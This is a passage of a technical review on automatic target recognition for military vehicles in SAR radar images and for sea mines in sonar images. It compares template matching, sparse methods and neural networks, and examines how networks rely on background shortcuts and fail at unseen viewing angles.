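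In *Modern Approaches in Deep Learning for SAR ATR*, Wilmanski, Kreucher and Lauer write that D. Morgan appears to have published the first result from a deep convolutional network on this task, in 2015. The network's input is an image of 128 by 128 pixels that records only the strength of each echo. The first layer has eighteen filters of 9 by 9 pixels. A pooling layer then reduces each block of 6 by 6 pixels in each filtered image to one number, for example the highest value in the block, so the exact position of a bright spot matters less. Two more layers of filters follow, and the network outputs a probability for each of the ten vehicles.

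The network has roughly 100,000 weights, while a library of 720 templates of, say, 40 by 40 pixels would contain more than a million numbers.

Morgan's network correctly classified nearly 93% of the images in the standard test. In 2016 Wilmanski and colleagues kept its arrangement of layers, changed mainly the training procedure, and reached about 98%. Their network's most common mistake was to label a BMP-2 fighting vehicle as a T-72. With another optimisation method, the same layers and images gave only 89 to 92%. The choice of optimiser could therefore determine whether a network did better or worse than an older recogniser.

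Engineers also still did much of the image preparation by hand. Pixel values in SAR images differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Simply scaling them to between 0 and 1, as is usual for photographs, leaves a few very bright reflections and pushes the rest of the vehicle close to zero. Kreucher tried six kinds of preprocessing on more than thirty networks, most of them designed for photographs, and trained each combination 100 times. Simple scaling worked poorly. The best results generally came from keeping only the 400 brightest of the 16,384 pixels and rounding them to six levels, a step engineers had already used for template matching. With suitable preprocessing, many networks designed for photographs did fairly well, though those designed for radar generally did better.

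The other manual task is augmentation, making altered copies of the training images so that the network learns to tolerate the changes. Engineers often rotate photographs, but a rotated SAR image would be physically wrong because a vehicle that turns relative to the radar reflects from different surfaces. Kreucher instead shifted the images slightly, added realistic radar clutter and blur, and swapped the brightness of some neighbouring pixels to imitate small differences between vehicles. Choosing these changes requires an engineer's knowledge of what does and does not vary in a radar image.

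### Templates and networks on the same test

The fairest published comparison of the two methods is in *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* (Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes a network that starts as a template matcher. Its filters are templates at 5-degree intervals, and before training, its output is the vehicle whose template fits best. Training can alter the templates, and it sets weights for how a match with one vehicle raises or lowers the scores of the others. For instance, a good match with a T-62 tank raises the score of the similar T-72, while a match with a wheeled vehicle can lower it.

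The researchers gave the network and an ordinary template matcher the same simulated images, then tested both on the real MSTAR images taken at 15 degrees. The template matcher got about 79% right and the network about 92%, so training seems to have removed more than half of the errors.

Some of that gain may have come from an estimate of the vehicle's direction, which the network used to give more weight to templates near that direction, whereas the template matcher searched all directions. Lincoln Laboratory had used direction estimates with templates 25 years earlier, so a template matcher that used them might have closed part of the gap. The estimates came from a separate trained network and were within 10 degrees (ignoring which end was the front) for 96.3% of the images, compared with 84.4% for a classical formula based on the longest straight edge.

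When Masarik and colleagues trained their recogniser on real images in the standard way, it reached 99.3%. They gave no template-matching score for that version of the test, and the Lincoln Laboratory figures can't be used instead because they come from other vehicles.

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared published scores for many more methods. Besides convolutional networks, these include methods based on hand-designed features and a family called sparse representation, which is closer to template matching. A sparse method tries to rebuild the new image as a weighted sum of a few stored ones, perhaps 0.6 times one T-72 image plus 0.3 times another. It chooses the vehicle whose stored images leave the smallest error. (Some versions also optimise the stored images, so the family is partly trained.)

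On the standard test with three versions of the T-72 and the BMP-2, networks were about 4 percentage points more accurate than sparse methods, and most feature-based methods scored lower. With only one version of each vehicle, the networks' lead was 0.7 points. These results come from different papers, whose researchers cropped the images differently and tuned their own methods, so the smaller difference in particular could easily be due to something other than training.

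### Changed vehicles and steeper angles

A few points on a test with nearly identical images would matter less if networks held up much better under altered conditions. In the scores Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf collected up to 2020, they generally did not:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Different variants of the BMP-2 | A network had the highest score, but most of the other methods tested were sparse |
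| Up to half of the vehicle hidden | Most kinds of method did well |
| Added noise | The best score came from combining sparse representation with a model of the vehicle's strongest reflections, by a negligible margin |
| Resolution reduced to 0.7 m | Most methods scored around 95%, and one network scored 100% |
| Depression angle of 30° | 17 of 18 methods scored between 91% and 99.6% |
| Depression angle of 45° | 17 of 18 methods scored between 69% and 92% |

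At 45 degrees, a sparse method with partly optimised stored images did best, at 91.7%. The only method the survey classes as a network scored 74.5%. The test has three vehicle types, so guessing would get a third of the answers right.

One trained system may have done better. In *SAR automatic target recognition based on convolutional neural networks*, Kechagias-Stamatis, Aouf and Belloni trained a classifier only on images taken at 17 degrees, using features from a network that others had trained on photographs. They report an average accuracy of 97.8% over tests at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. If this is an average over all images, it could hide a weaker result at 45 degrees, because almost two thirds of the available test images were taken at 15 degrees.

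The test with hidden vehicles is also easier than it sounds, because researchers usually just set part of the image to zero. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that real obstacles have different effects: a building casts a radar shadow over the vehicle, and a nearby tree adds its own bright reflections.

### A benchmark with no room left

All the scores so far date from before 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. By 2018, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf had reported a score of 99.86% in *Fusing deep learning and sparse coding for SAR ATR* by combining a network with sparse representation. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, November 2026) tested two modern networks on the 3,203 standard images, one first trained on photographs and the other on about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1%, or about 29 mistakes each.

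A benchmark with scores this high cannot measure how much better a new method is. Halving the remaining mistakes would raise the score by less than half a point, or about 14 images. Chance alone would move a score of 99.1% by up to about 0.3 points either way even if the images were independent, and they are far from independent because images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical. Adding more test images of the same ten vehicle types would do little to fix this.

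The high scores are also weak evidence of performance in the field. Masarik and colleagues argue that nearly any reasonable method should exceed 99% on the standard test, because the training and test images show the same vehicles on the same patches of ground. The same radar recorded both sets on successive passes, and the same software processed them. A network can even use the ground around a vehicle to identify it. A military user would rarely have training images of the individual tank it wants to recognise, let alone of the field where the tank is parked.

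Researchers have kept using MSTAR anyway. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the studies on target recognition in SAR images still relied on it, and *SAR-GTR* (2025) calls it insufficient for testing current algorithms. To replace it, Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR, the largest public set of SAR vehicle images. The two sets compare as follows:

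| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10 military types | 40 civilian types |
| Surroundings | Grass | City, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil |
| Depression angles | Mostly 15° and 17° | 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° |
| Radar frequency bands | 1 | 2 |
| Resolution | 0.3 m | 0.12 to 0.15 m |
| Position of the vehicle | Centred | Varies |
| Images | 14,557 | 97,375 |

Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this total counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems. The set is therefore about seven times as large as MSTAR. It contains cars, buses, vans and trucks, so a good score on it is only indirect evidence of how well a system recognizes tanks.

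The new set does separate current methods. The ten classifiers that Liu and colleagues tried scored between 76.4% and 96.4% on its standard test. SARATR-X, the network Shaya also used, which was pretrained on radar images, scored highest. When the training and test images came from different scenes or viewing angles, no classifier reached 45%.

Even the 96.4% is probably too high. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations (combinations of the orientations of the waves sent and received), and the standard test randomly assigns 70% of all images to the training set. If the four images of each view are assigned separately, about 97% of the test images have at least one counterpart in the training set that shows the same vehicle in the same place from the same angle.

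ATRNet-STAR also does not show how much training improves recognition over template matching, because Liu and colleagues tested ten neural-network classifiers and no template matcher.

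## How far vehicle recognition depends on background and viewing angle

A network that scores 99% on MSTAR may be recognising the background as well as the vehicles, because the training and test images share the same ground. Shaya tested how strong this shortcut is by removing the vehicles from the images and training networks on what was left.

### Recognition with the vehicle removed

Shaya's main network was ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network that others had already trained on photographs. Its input was an image of 128 by 128 pixels in one of four versions:

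- the whole image
- the background only, with a black square over the vehicle
- the vehicle only, with everything outside the square black
- a map of where the black square lies, with no radar data at all

Shaya trained and tested the network separately on each version, three times with different random seeds. The average accuracies were:

| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Position only | Guessing |
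|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 10 types | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | not needed (vehicles centred) | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 types | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

The three runs differed by only a point or so, which means that luck in training can't explain these results. (The 90.8% is below the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues got from a ConvNeXt network because Shaya used at most 800 training images per type.)

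With the vehicle blacked out, the network still did seven times better than guessing on MSTAR and 25 times better on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya took several precautions against leaving traces of the vehicle in the data. The black square is the same size in every image of a test, because a larger square over a bus would have revealed the bus. The program adjusts each image's brightness using only the visible pixels. Otherwise a very bright vehicle would have made its surroundings darker, even after its removal. In ATRNet-STAR the vehicles are off centre, so the square's position might have been a clue, but a network given only the position got just 5.2% right.

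Shadows were another possible clue. With a square of 64 by 64 pixels covering the middle of an MSTAR image, the end of a long shadow might still be visible, and accuracy was 74.9%. A square of 96 by 96 pixels left only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide, yet accuracy dropped by less than two points. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch got 61.8% right from the same frame and 39.9% from a frame 8 pixels wide, so the effect doesn't depend on a large network or on earlier training with photographs.

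On MSTAR, the vehicle-only score is almost as high as the score for whole images. Either the vehicle crop or the background alone is therefore enough for most answers, and it would be wrong to attribute three quarters of the recognition to the grass. The "vehicle-only" crops also include more than the vehicle. In ATRNet-STAR the typical box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45 pixels, so more than two thirds of Shaya's 80-by-80 square is ground or shadow. Shaya reports a cleaner test on MSTAR, in which Heiligers and Huizing (2018) cut the vehicles out along their outlines and a network still reached 97.2%.

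The 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR may be partly due to the random split, which can put the same view, in different polarisations, in both the training and test sets. Even with Shaya's smaller training set, about 65% of the test images could have such a counterpart in training, and the network could have recognised the patch of ground rather than the vehicle. Shaya avoided making new random splits because of such near-duplicates, but the official split has the same problem.

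### What networks use when they have the whole image

Shaya's background-only test shows how well a network can identify vehicles from the ground alone, but a network given the whole image might still ignore the ground. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested this in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* by training a network on whole MSTAR images and blacking out parts of them only in the test. Hiding the vehicle cut accuracy from 98% to 27%, and hiding the ground cut it almost as much, to 33%.

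The effect varied greatly between vehicle types. The network recognised every BTR-70 armoured carrier in the whole images, but only 5% of them when the ground was blacked out, and 70% from the ground alone. It recognised 99% of the ZSU anti-aircraft guns from the vehicle alone. It recognised 97% of the lorries from the ground alone, although Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may have labelled all uncertain images "lorry".

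A black area in a test image is itself a change of conditions if the training images had none. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, used a more natural test, replacing the grass around each vehicle with other ground that the same radar had recorded. The accuracy of six networks fell by 48 to 73 percentage points. Unfamiliar black areas therefore can't be the main reason accuracy falls, and networks trained in the usual way seem to depend on the ground.

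Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, estimated how much recognition depends on the background. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and ground, and measured the network's score for the correct vehicle type with every combination of the three. A region's Shapley value, which measures its contribution, is the average rise in the score when that region is added, over all the orders in which the three can be added. In eight networks, the ground accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. The network with the highest test accuracy, a ConvNeXt, was also the one that depended most on the ground, at 50%.

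Part of the cause is brightness. Suppose tanks have an average pixel value of 100 and the grass around them 25, a ratio of four to one. If trucks are just as bright but stand on wetter grass with a value of 35, their ratio is less than three to one, and a network can tell many of them apart without using their shape. In MSTAR, the ratio for each type is nearly the same in the training and test images. Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the ground at random to make the ratios similar for all types, and the ground's contribution decreased. But the larger networks still used the ground, apparently because they also responded to the texture of the grass. All the fields were flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the plants can differ from spot to spot.

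### An older problem than neural networks

Researchers discovered this shortcut about ten years before deep convolutional networks were applied to MSTAR. Shaya credits Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) with showing that several recognition methods got high scores by exploiting clutter common to the training and test images. These methods predate the deep networks of 2015 and later, but some may still have been trained, because many recognisers of that time passed hand-designed features to a trained classifier. Shaya calls them only "several ATR methods", so it is unclear from this account whether simple template matching had the same weakness.

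The arithmetic of template matching suggests that it can. Suppose a template has 1,600 pixels, of which the vehicle covers 300. A new image shows a tank on bright grass, but the engineers recorded the tank template on darker grass and the truck template on bright grass:

| | Tank template | Truck template |
|---|---|---|
| Difference at each vehicle pixel | 4 | 10 |
| Difference at each ground pixel | 5 | 0 |
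| Mean squared error | 23.3 | 18.8 |

The truck template has the smaller error, although the tank template fits the vehicle much better. This is because the formula gives every pixel equal weight, and there are more than four times as many ground pixels as vehicle pixels.

An engineer can predict this failure from the formula and leave the ground out of the template. Kreucher's preprocessing, which keeps only the 400 brightest pixels of an image, should also discard most of the grass for both template matchers and networks. Without such a step, engineers may discover that a trained network relies on the background only if they think to test for it. Shaya's controls require only two extra training runs for each test.

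Scale models offer another way to test whether recognition depends on the background. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, started a new image collection because some methods had performed well on MSTAR with the targets hidden. The training and test images have different laboratory backgrounds. A network later reached 92% on this set, but it only had to distinguish three vehicle types.

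### New surroundings

A shortcut does little harm as long as the surroundings stay the same. ATRNet-STAR includes a test for what happens when they change, in which networks train on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and then have to recognise them in a city, a factory area and woodland. Shaya repeated the controls under these conditions:

| Input | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
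|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new scenes the network scored higher without the background, by 8.6 points in the factory area, 8 in the city and about 4 in woodland. The background had helped in the training scenes but caused errors in these. Liu and colleagues had suspected that background interference caused the low scores on this test, and Shaya's figures confirm that it is one cause.

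The visible surroundings are probably not the main cause of the lost accuracy, which still fell from 94.7% to 30.8% when most of them were blacked out. Some of this loss may come from the ground left visible around the vehicle, but nearby buildings and trees also change the image of the vehicle itself. The training data were also narrow, since 29 of the 40 vehicle types appeared only on sandstone. A network trained in a dozen kinds of surroundings might lose much less accuracy.

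The vehicles in this test are also all civilian. The network has to distinguish 13 models of car, among many other types, and two similar cars are surely harder to tell apart than a tank and a lorry. An army that only needs to know whether an object is a tank could get far better results. However, MSTAR's images of military vehicles allow the same background shortcut, so there is no reason to expect tanks to be free of it.

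### Attempts to remove the shortcut

Showing the network only the vehicle would remove the influence of the background, but it requires the vehicle's outline. The precise outlines for MSTAR come from three-dimensional models of each known type, and Peng and colleagues point out that a user is unlikely to have such an outline before identifying the vehicle. A square around the vehicle requires only its position, which a detector could supply, though less exactly than the hand-labelled boxes that Shaya used.

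Researchers can instead vary the background during training. Peng and colleagues copied the MSTAR images and replaced the grass with random noise or plain black. They trained the network to classify both the original and the copy correctly, with a penalty for any difference between the internal features it computed for the two. If only the background differs, this form of contrastive training pushes the network towards features that depend on the vehicle and its shadow.

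With this training, replacing the grass with other real ground lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, compared with 48 to 73 points without it. Accuracy on the normal test fell by at most 1.3 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on the altered copies, since the penalty on feature differences added only about 4 points on real ground.

Even after the new training, three general-purpose networks lost 18 to 22 points when Peng and colleagues made the ground about 40% brighter relative to the vehicle. The test used replacement ground from the same radar and did not include trees or buildings that hide part of a vehicle.

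Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, added a different penalty to training and report higher accuracy on MSTAR with every network they tried. This is weak evidence that the penalty reduces reliance on the background, because that reliance itself raises accuracy on MSTAR.

ATRNet-STAR's scene-change test is more informative. HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle during training, was the best of the ten classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested. It scored 33.6%, slightly more than Shaya's network scored when shown only the vehicle. In woodland it reached 27.6%, while no other network using ordinary brightness images exceeded 7%. Networks that also used the phase of the radar echo scored 26.1% and 29.7% overall. Helping a network to separate the vehicle from the ground therefore improves recognition,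 but even the best network was wrong about two thirds of the time.

### Networks pretrained on radar images

Researchers also hope that a network trained on a wide range of radar images would be less easily misled. A foundation model is a network trained on a large and varied collection of data, and other researchers then adapt it to particular tasks. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assessed 115 such models that could be useful for SAR images.

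Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained *SARATR-X*, one of the best-known models of this kind, on about 180,000 radar images from 14 collections, without labels. The training program hides parts of an image, and the network has to predict the patterns of brightness change there at several scales. It doesn't predict the pixels themselves because radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that would be useless to learn.

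Shaya adapted SARATR-X to the same tests as ConvNeXt. The two networks were about equally accurate on whole images, but with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was 5.9 points more accurate on MSTAR and 4.2 points more on ATRNet-STAR, and it was ahead in every run. Pretraining on radar images had apparently strengthened the shortcut of identifying vehicles from the rest of the image.

SARATR-X and ConvNeXt both did poorly in new scenes. On whole images, SARATR-X got 16.8% right and ConvNeXt got 22.8%. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt, so the ranking probably depends on details of the training.

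Shaya suggests that predicting hidden parts of radar images may teach a network a lot about terrain, but has not tested this. A simpler possible explanation for the MSTAR result is that SARATR-X's pretraining collection included MSTAR images, though not the test images, so the network had already processed pictures of that grass. This can't explain the result on ATRNet-STAR, which was not in the collection. Shaya tried only one foundation model with one training procedure, so other models might behave differently.

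A newer version, described in *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), scores even higher on the usual tests, with 98.4% on ATRNet-STAR and 98.7% on MSTAR after training only a simple classifier on top of the pretrained network. In a separate comparison on MSTAR, one labelled image of each vehicle type was enough for 93.4%. One image shows a vehicle from only one side, but the brightness and texture of the grass are similar from all sides, so the network may be relying partly on the background. Repeating the test with the vehicles removed would help check this.

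Overlapping data make these scores harder to interpret. The pretraining collection for SARATR-X-v2 contains 68,091 images from ATRNet-STAR, the same number as the standard training set, which covers all five scenes. If the two sets are the same, researchers can no longer use ATRNet-STAR to test this network on surroundings it has never processed. Chen and colleagues warn of such overlap between pretraining and test data for radar foundation models in general.

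### Steeper and shallower views

For a given aircraft height, the depression angle depends on the distance to the target, so vehicles will often appear at angles missing from a recogniser's training data. Shaya tested ConvNeXt after training it on each of the 14 selections of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles. Each selection had 230 images per vehicle type, so adding an angle did not add data.

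At the angles used in training, accuracy was between 71% and 89%. At other angles, it depended mainly on the distance to the nearest training angle, averaging 57% at 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 and 26% at 45. Training on more angles did not help. For images taken at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0%, and training at both 30 and 60 gave 71.3%. Training at 15 and 30 gave only 63.9%, because half of the training images then came from 15 degrees, a less useful angle.

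More training images from the wrong angle don't help much either. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network on almost three times as many images as Shaya used, all taken at 15 degrees. It was 9 percentage points more accurate than Shaya's network on test images taken at 30 degrees, 4 points more accurate at 45, and no better at 60. The training procedures differed, so the comparison is rough.

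Gaps of the same size were not equally difficult. Between 30 and 45 degrees, accuracy was about 71% in either direction, but a network trained at 45 degrees reached only 41.6% at 60. Shaya thinks that shadows, displaced echoes and the strongest reflections may all change fastest at steep angles. For shadows this is not true, as the figures for a van 2 metres tall show:

| Depression angle | Length of the shadow | Displacement of the roof |
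|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 30° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |

The roof appears displaced because the radar sorts echoes by distance, and the roof is closer to the radar than the ground below it. The displacement equals the roof's height multiplied by the tangent of the depression angle. Between 45 and 60 degrees, the displacement grows by 1.5 metres, its largest change in the table and about ten pixels at ATRNet-STAR's resolution. The shadow shortens by 0.8 metres, its smallest change. Displacement is therefore the more plausible explanation, although nobody has tested it separately.

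The radar's viewing angle matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues also trained networks on views from only one sixth of the circle around the vehicle and tested them on the rest. The best network got 29% right. Accuracy was highest, up to 47%, on the neighbouring sixth that mirrors the training views, probably because the left and right sides of most vehicles look alike.

### A vehicle missing from the library

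A military user might have images of most vehicles at most angles but lack a few. Shaya imitated this by training on two angles and leaving out ten of the 40 types at the test angle. Each type was left out once, and every type had the same total number of training images.

| Gap for the missing types | Accuracy if all types lack the test angle | Accuracy on missing types if the others have it | Accuracy on the other types | Images of missing types given a library type's name |
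|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Completing the library for 30 types made recognition of the other ten worse. At a gap of 45 degrees, 98% of the wrong answers named a vehicle with images at the test angle, compared with about 77% if the network had guessed at random. Shaya's explanation is that the network learns to treat a steep view as evidence for the 30 library types, because every training image taken at 60 degrees shows one of them.

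A template matcher would probably make the same mistake, because a tank seen at 60 degrees may resemble a truck template made at 60 degrees more than a tank template made at 15. But the Lincoln Laboratory program could answer "unknown" if nothing fitted well, whereas Shaya's network had to choose one of the 40 types. Shaya calls the network's wrong answers confident, but the experiment counted only which type scored highest, so requiring a minimum score might have caught some of them.

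Shaya proposes a precaution that doesn't require a better network. The user always knows the depression angle, so the program can compare it with the closest angle in the image library for each vehicle and pass the decision to an analyst if the gap is large. Checking only the vehicle that the network names would not be enough, because the library usually has images of that vehicle at the right angle. The program would have to check every vehicle that might be in the area, and if the library lacked images of just one type near a given angle, every image taken at that angle could go to the analyst.

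## Finding sea mines with sonar

Navies searching for mines have similar problems to armies searching for tanks, because a mine also looks different from another angle or on different ground. But a mine on the seabed usually stays where it is, so an underwater drone can survey an area, return to its ship, and go back with an updated recogniser.

The drone's sonar sends pulses of sound to each side and records the echoes, which build up an image of the seabed line by line. Synthetic aperture sonar combines the echoes from many pulses into a much sharper image, as SAR does with radar.

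### A bright echo and a shadow

A mine lying on sand reflects sound strongly from its near side and blocks the sound from reaching the seabed behind it. In the image it appears as a bright patch, the highlight, with a dark shadow on the far side. If the sonar is H metres above the seabed and the object is h metres high and R metres away horizontally, the shadow has the length

L = h × R / (H − h).

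From a height of 10 metres, an object half a metre high casts a shadow of 2.6 metres at a distance of 50 metres and 5.3 metres at 100. An engineer can also rearrange the formula to estimate the object's height from its shadow:

h = L × H / (R + L).

Hand-written detectors look for this pattern directly. Hydro International's *Automated Side-scan Data Analysis* describes one for seabed surveys that searches for a peak followed by a shadow. It compares each stretch of the signal with its neighbours, as CFAR does in radar, and gives each object a score proportional to its width times its height. According to *Through-the-sensor performance estimation of the Mondrian detection algorithm in sonar imagery*, the Mondrian detector, which NATO researchers have used, compares the average brightness of small patches with thresholds. The patches vary in size, partly because the shadow is generally larger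 than the highlight.

### Measuring shape, shadow and texture

After the detector found a candidate, a program usually divided the image into highlight, shadow and background and measured each part. *Deep Neural Networks For Marine Debris Detection In Sonar Images* (Valdenegro Toro, 2019) reviews many of these methods. Some measurements describe the shadow's shape, including its area, how elongated it is, and how close it comes to a circle or rectangle. Others compare the brightness of the highlight and shadow with that of the seabed. A classifier then used these measurements to decide whether the candidate was a mine. The classifier was often trained, so many of these systems combined hand-written algorithms with a trained model.

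Some programs needed no training images of real mines. In 2004, Reed, Petillot and Bell simulated the shadows of a cylinder, a sphere and a cone, and compared the outline of each real shadow with the simulated ones. They used the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point on one outline and the nearest point on the other. With several views of each object, the program recognised 98.3% of spheres and 93.9% of cylinders, but only 67.5% of cones.

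Myers and Fawcett (2010) used a program that sorted the pixels of each sonar image into five levels, from bright echo to dark shadow, and compared the result with simulated templates of four simple shapes. It was right 92% to 97% of the time, depending on the shape. Ordinary template matching on the unprocessed images was right 62% to 92% of the time, so the hand-written sorting step helped most with the hardest shape.

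More measurements did not always help. Fawcett and colleagues (2007) used 38 measurements of the shadow and 57 of the highlight, plus a statistical summary of the image, and reached about 90%. But a classifier that received the pixels themselves did almost as well, which suggests that the 95 measurements added little.

A recogniser that relies on shadows is also limited to one way of surveying. *Target Detection and Segmentation in Circular-Scan Synthetic-Aperture-Sonar Images* (Sledge, Emigh and colleagues, 2021) uses images from drones that circle an object. These images show the object's shape better, but the shadows are often faint because sound arrives from all sides. Sledge and colleagues, most of them at a US Navy laboratory, expected most older detectors to work poorly on such images, so they trained a network instead.

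### Sand ripples and false alarms

With the sonar at the same height of 10 metres, a sand ridge only 10 centimetres high casts a half-metre shadow at a distance of 50 metres. A field of sand ripples therefore produces row after row of highlights with shadows behind them, and these shadows can run into a real mine's shadow and spoil its outline. On rocky ground, boulders about the size of a mine cause false alarms. The US Navy SBIR research call *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* says that existing recognisers were designed for uniform seabeds and do worse among clutter and marine life.

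Suppose a recogniser gives one false alarm per square kilometre on flat sand and 25 on ripples. A survey covering eight square kilometres of flat sand and two of ripples would produce 58 false alarms, 50 of them from the rippled fifth of the area. At 20 minutes per inspection, checking them all would take about 19 hours. Raising the detection threshold everywhere would reduce the false alarms, but the recogniser would also miss more mines on the flat sand, where it was working well.

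Identifying the seabed type first is better. *Fast target detection in synthetic aperture sonar imagery* (Williams, 2015) describes a hand-written detector that also finds ripples and estimates their direction. Ripples cast strong shadows when sound crosses them and hardly any when it travels along the crests. A planner can then raise the detection threshold only where there are ripples, or send the drone past them from another side.

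Training has brought little improvement in classifying the seabed from sonar images. Köhntopp, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), whose results Valdenegro Toro reports, sorted synthetic aperture sonar images into flat, rippled and rocky seabed. A convolutional network got 98.7% right. The best hand-chosen feature, fractal dimension, got 97.7% when used with a trained classifier. Fractal dimension measures how much extra roughness appears at finer scales. Wavelet features, which measure detail at several scales, reached 94.9%.

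The network would misclassify 13 images in a thousand, compared with 23 for the fractal dimension. That is a real reduction if it holds up elsewhere, but it could not have been much larger, because the three seabeds differ so much in texture that a single well-chosen number nearly separates them.

### Networks, hand-made features and a human expert

Telling mines from other objects is harder than telling ripples from flat sand. In 2016, David Williams, then at NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation in Italy, trained networks on more than 65,000 sonar images. The targets were cylinders, wedges and truncated cones, and the other objects included rocks, a washing machine, a diving bottle and a weighted duffel bag. According to Valdenegro Toro, a ten-layer network did better than an older type of trained classifier in all three of Williams's tests.

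Hand-made features still outperformed learned ones in at least one comparison. Buß, Steiniger and colleagues (2018) used data from a diver-detection sonar, with 490 examples of divers and about 114,000 of other things. A simple neural network given hand-made features had an AUC of 0.99, against 0.93 for convolutional networks working from the images, and produced 89% fewer false alarms. (The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target, so guessing gives 0.5.) Valdenegro Toro attributes the result to the shortage of divers in the data and the knowledge engineers had built into the features, which is plausible with only 490 examples to learn from.

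A more realistic test of networks would use seabeds surveyed in exercises that took place after the training data was collected. *Additional Representations for Improving Synthetic Aperture Sonar Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gerg and Williams, 2018) came close to this with about 56,000 image patches from 13 naval exercises. Gerg and Williams trained on eight exercises from 2008 to 2013 and tested on five from 2014 to 2017. The hand-written Mondrian detector first picked out the patches, which cut the ratio of clutter to targets from roughly 1,000:1 to about 10:1. A network with only about 11,000 parameters then classified them.

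The network's overall AUC was 0.984, but its AUC on individual exercises ranged from 0.946 to 0.995. In the worst exercise, it scored a random piece of clutter above a random target 5.4% of the time. A much larger network that others had first trained on photographs reduced this to 1.9%. The scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the test images to decide when to stop training.

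When Gerg and Williams mapped some of the small network's final weights back onto the image, they found a pattern of highlight and shadow much like the one engineers had written into their detectors. A version of the network that also received the image's frequency spectrum grouped images by exercise, although it had not been given that information. The cause may have been sediment, seabed texture or differences in signal processing. Sediment and seabed texture could be background shortcuts, like the grass around tanks.

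Williams later compared small networks with a human expert in *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* (2021). The networks had a thousand to a million times fewer parameters than usual, yet matched or exceeded the expert's performance on sonar images from varied seabeds. The paper describes this as the first large-scale sonar study in which an algorithm compared favourably with a person. Small networks are attractive for drones, which have limited computing power.

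The comparison covers only image classification, which is one part of a sonar operator's work. An operator may also know that fishermen have been active nearby, or ask for another pass from a different side. Still, sorting images takes sailors a lot of time. Officials at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, told reporters that trained models on underwater drones had mostly taken over distinguishing fish traps from explosives, according to the shipping news site gCaptain.

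### Large networks at a new site

Sonar researchers long preferred small networks because they had few labelled images and feared overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training data and does badly on new data. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) challenged this preference in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*. They tested 14 networks with 22 million to 303 million parameters against two smaller ones from earlier sonar research.

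The data came from three places with different seabeds and water conditions. The researchers trained each network on data from two of them and tested it on the third, repeating this until each place had served as the test site. They used about 18,500 image patches from each place, with roughly four pieces of clutter for every target.

The main score was average precision, which averages the precision over the whole range of detection probabilities. The two smaller networks scored 55.4 and 57.0, and the best large one scored 89.5. The table shows four of the six designs, each in a smaller and a larger version, at three stages of preparation:

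| Network | Parameters (millions) | Trained on sonar only | First trained on photographs | With further measures against overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 57.4 | 67.8 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.4 | 74.4 | 82.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 23 | 57.6 | 74.8 | 79.9 |
| ResNeXt-152 | 58 | 53.2 | 71.4 | 89.5 |
| Swin-Tiny | 28 | 57.1 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| Swin-Base | 87 | 52.2 | 75.9 | 84.7 |
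| ViT-Small | 22 | 50.7 | 52.0 | 67.6 |
| ViT-Large | 303 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 67.1 |

The gains came with pretraining on photographs and with measures such as adding altered copies of the training images, not with size alone. When the networks trained only on sonar images, the larger version of a network usually did worse than the smaller one, and none of the eight was clearly better than the two small networks from earlier research. For Swin-Base, zooming and rotating the images added about nine points, although rotation turns the shadow away from the direction of the sound, which can't happen in a real sonar image.

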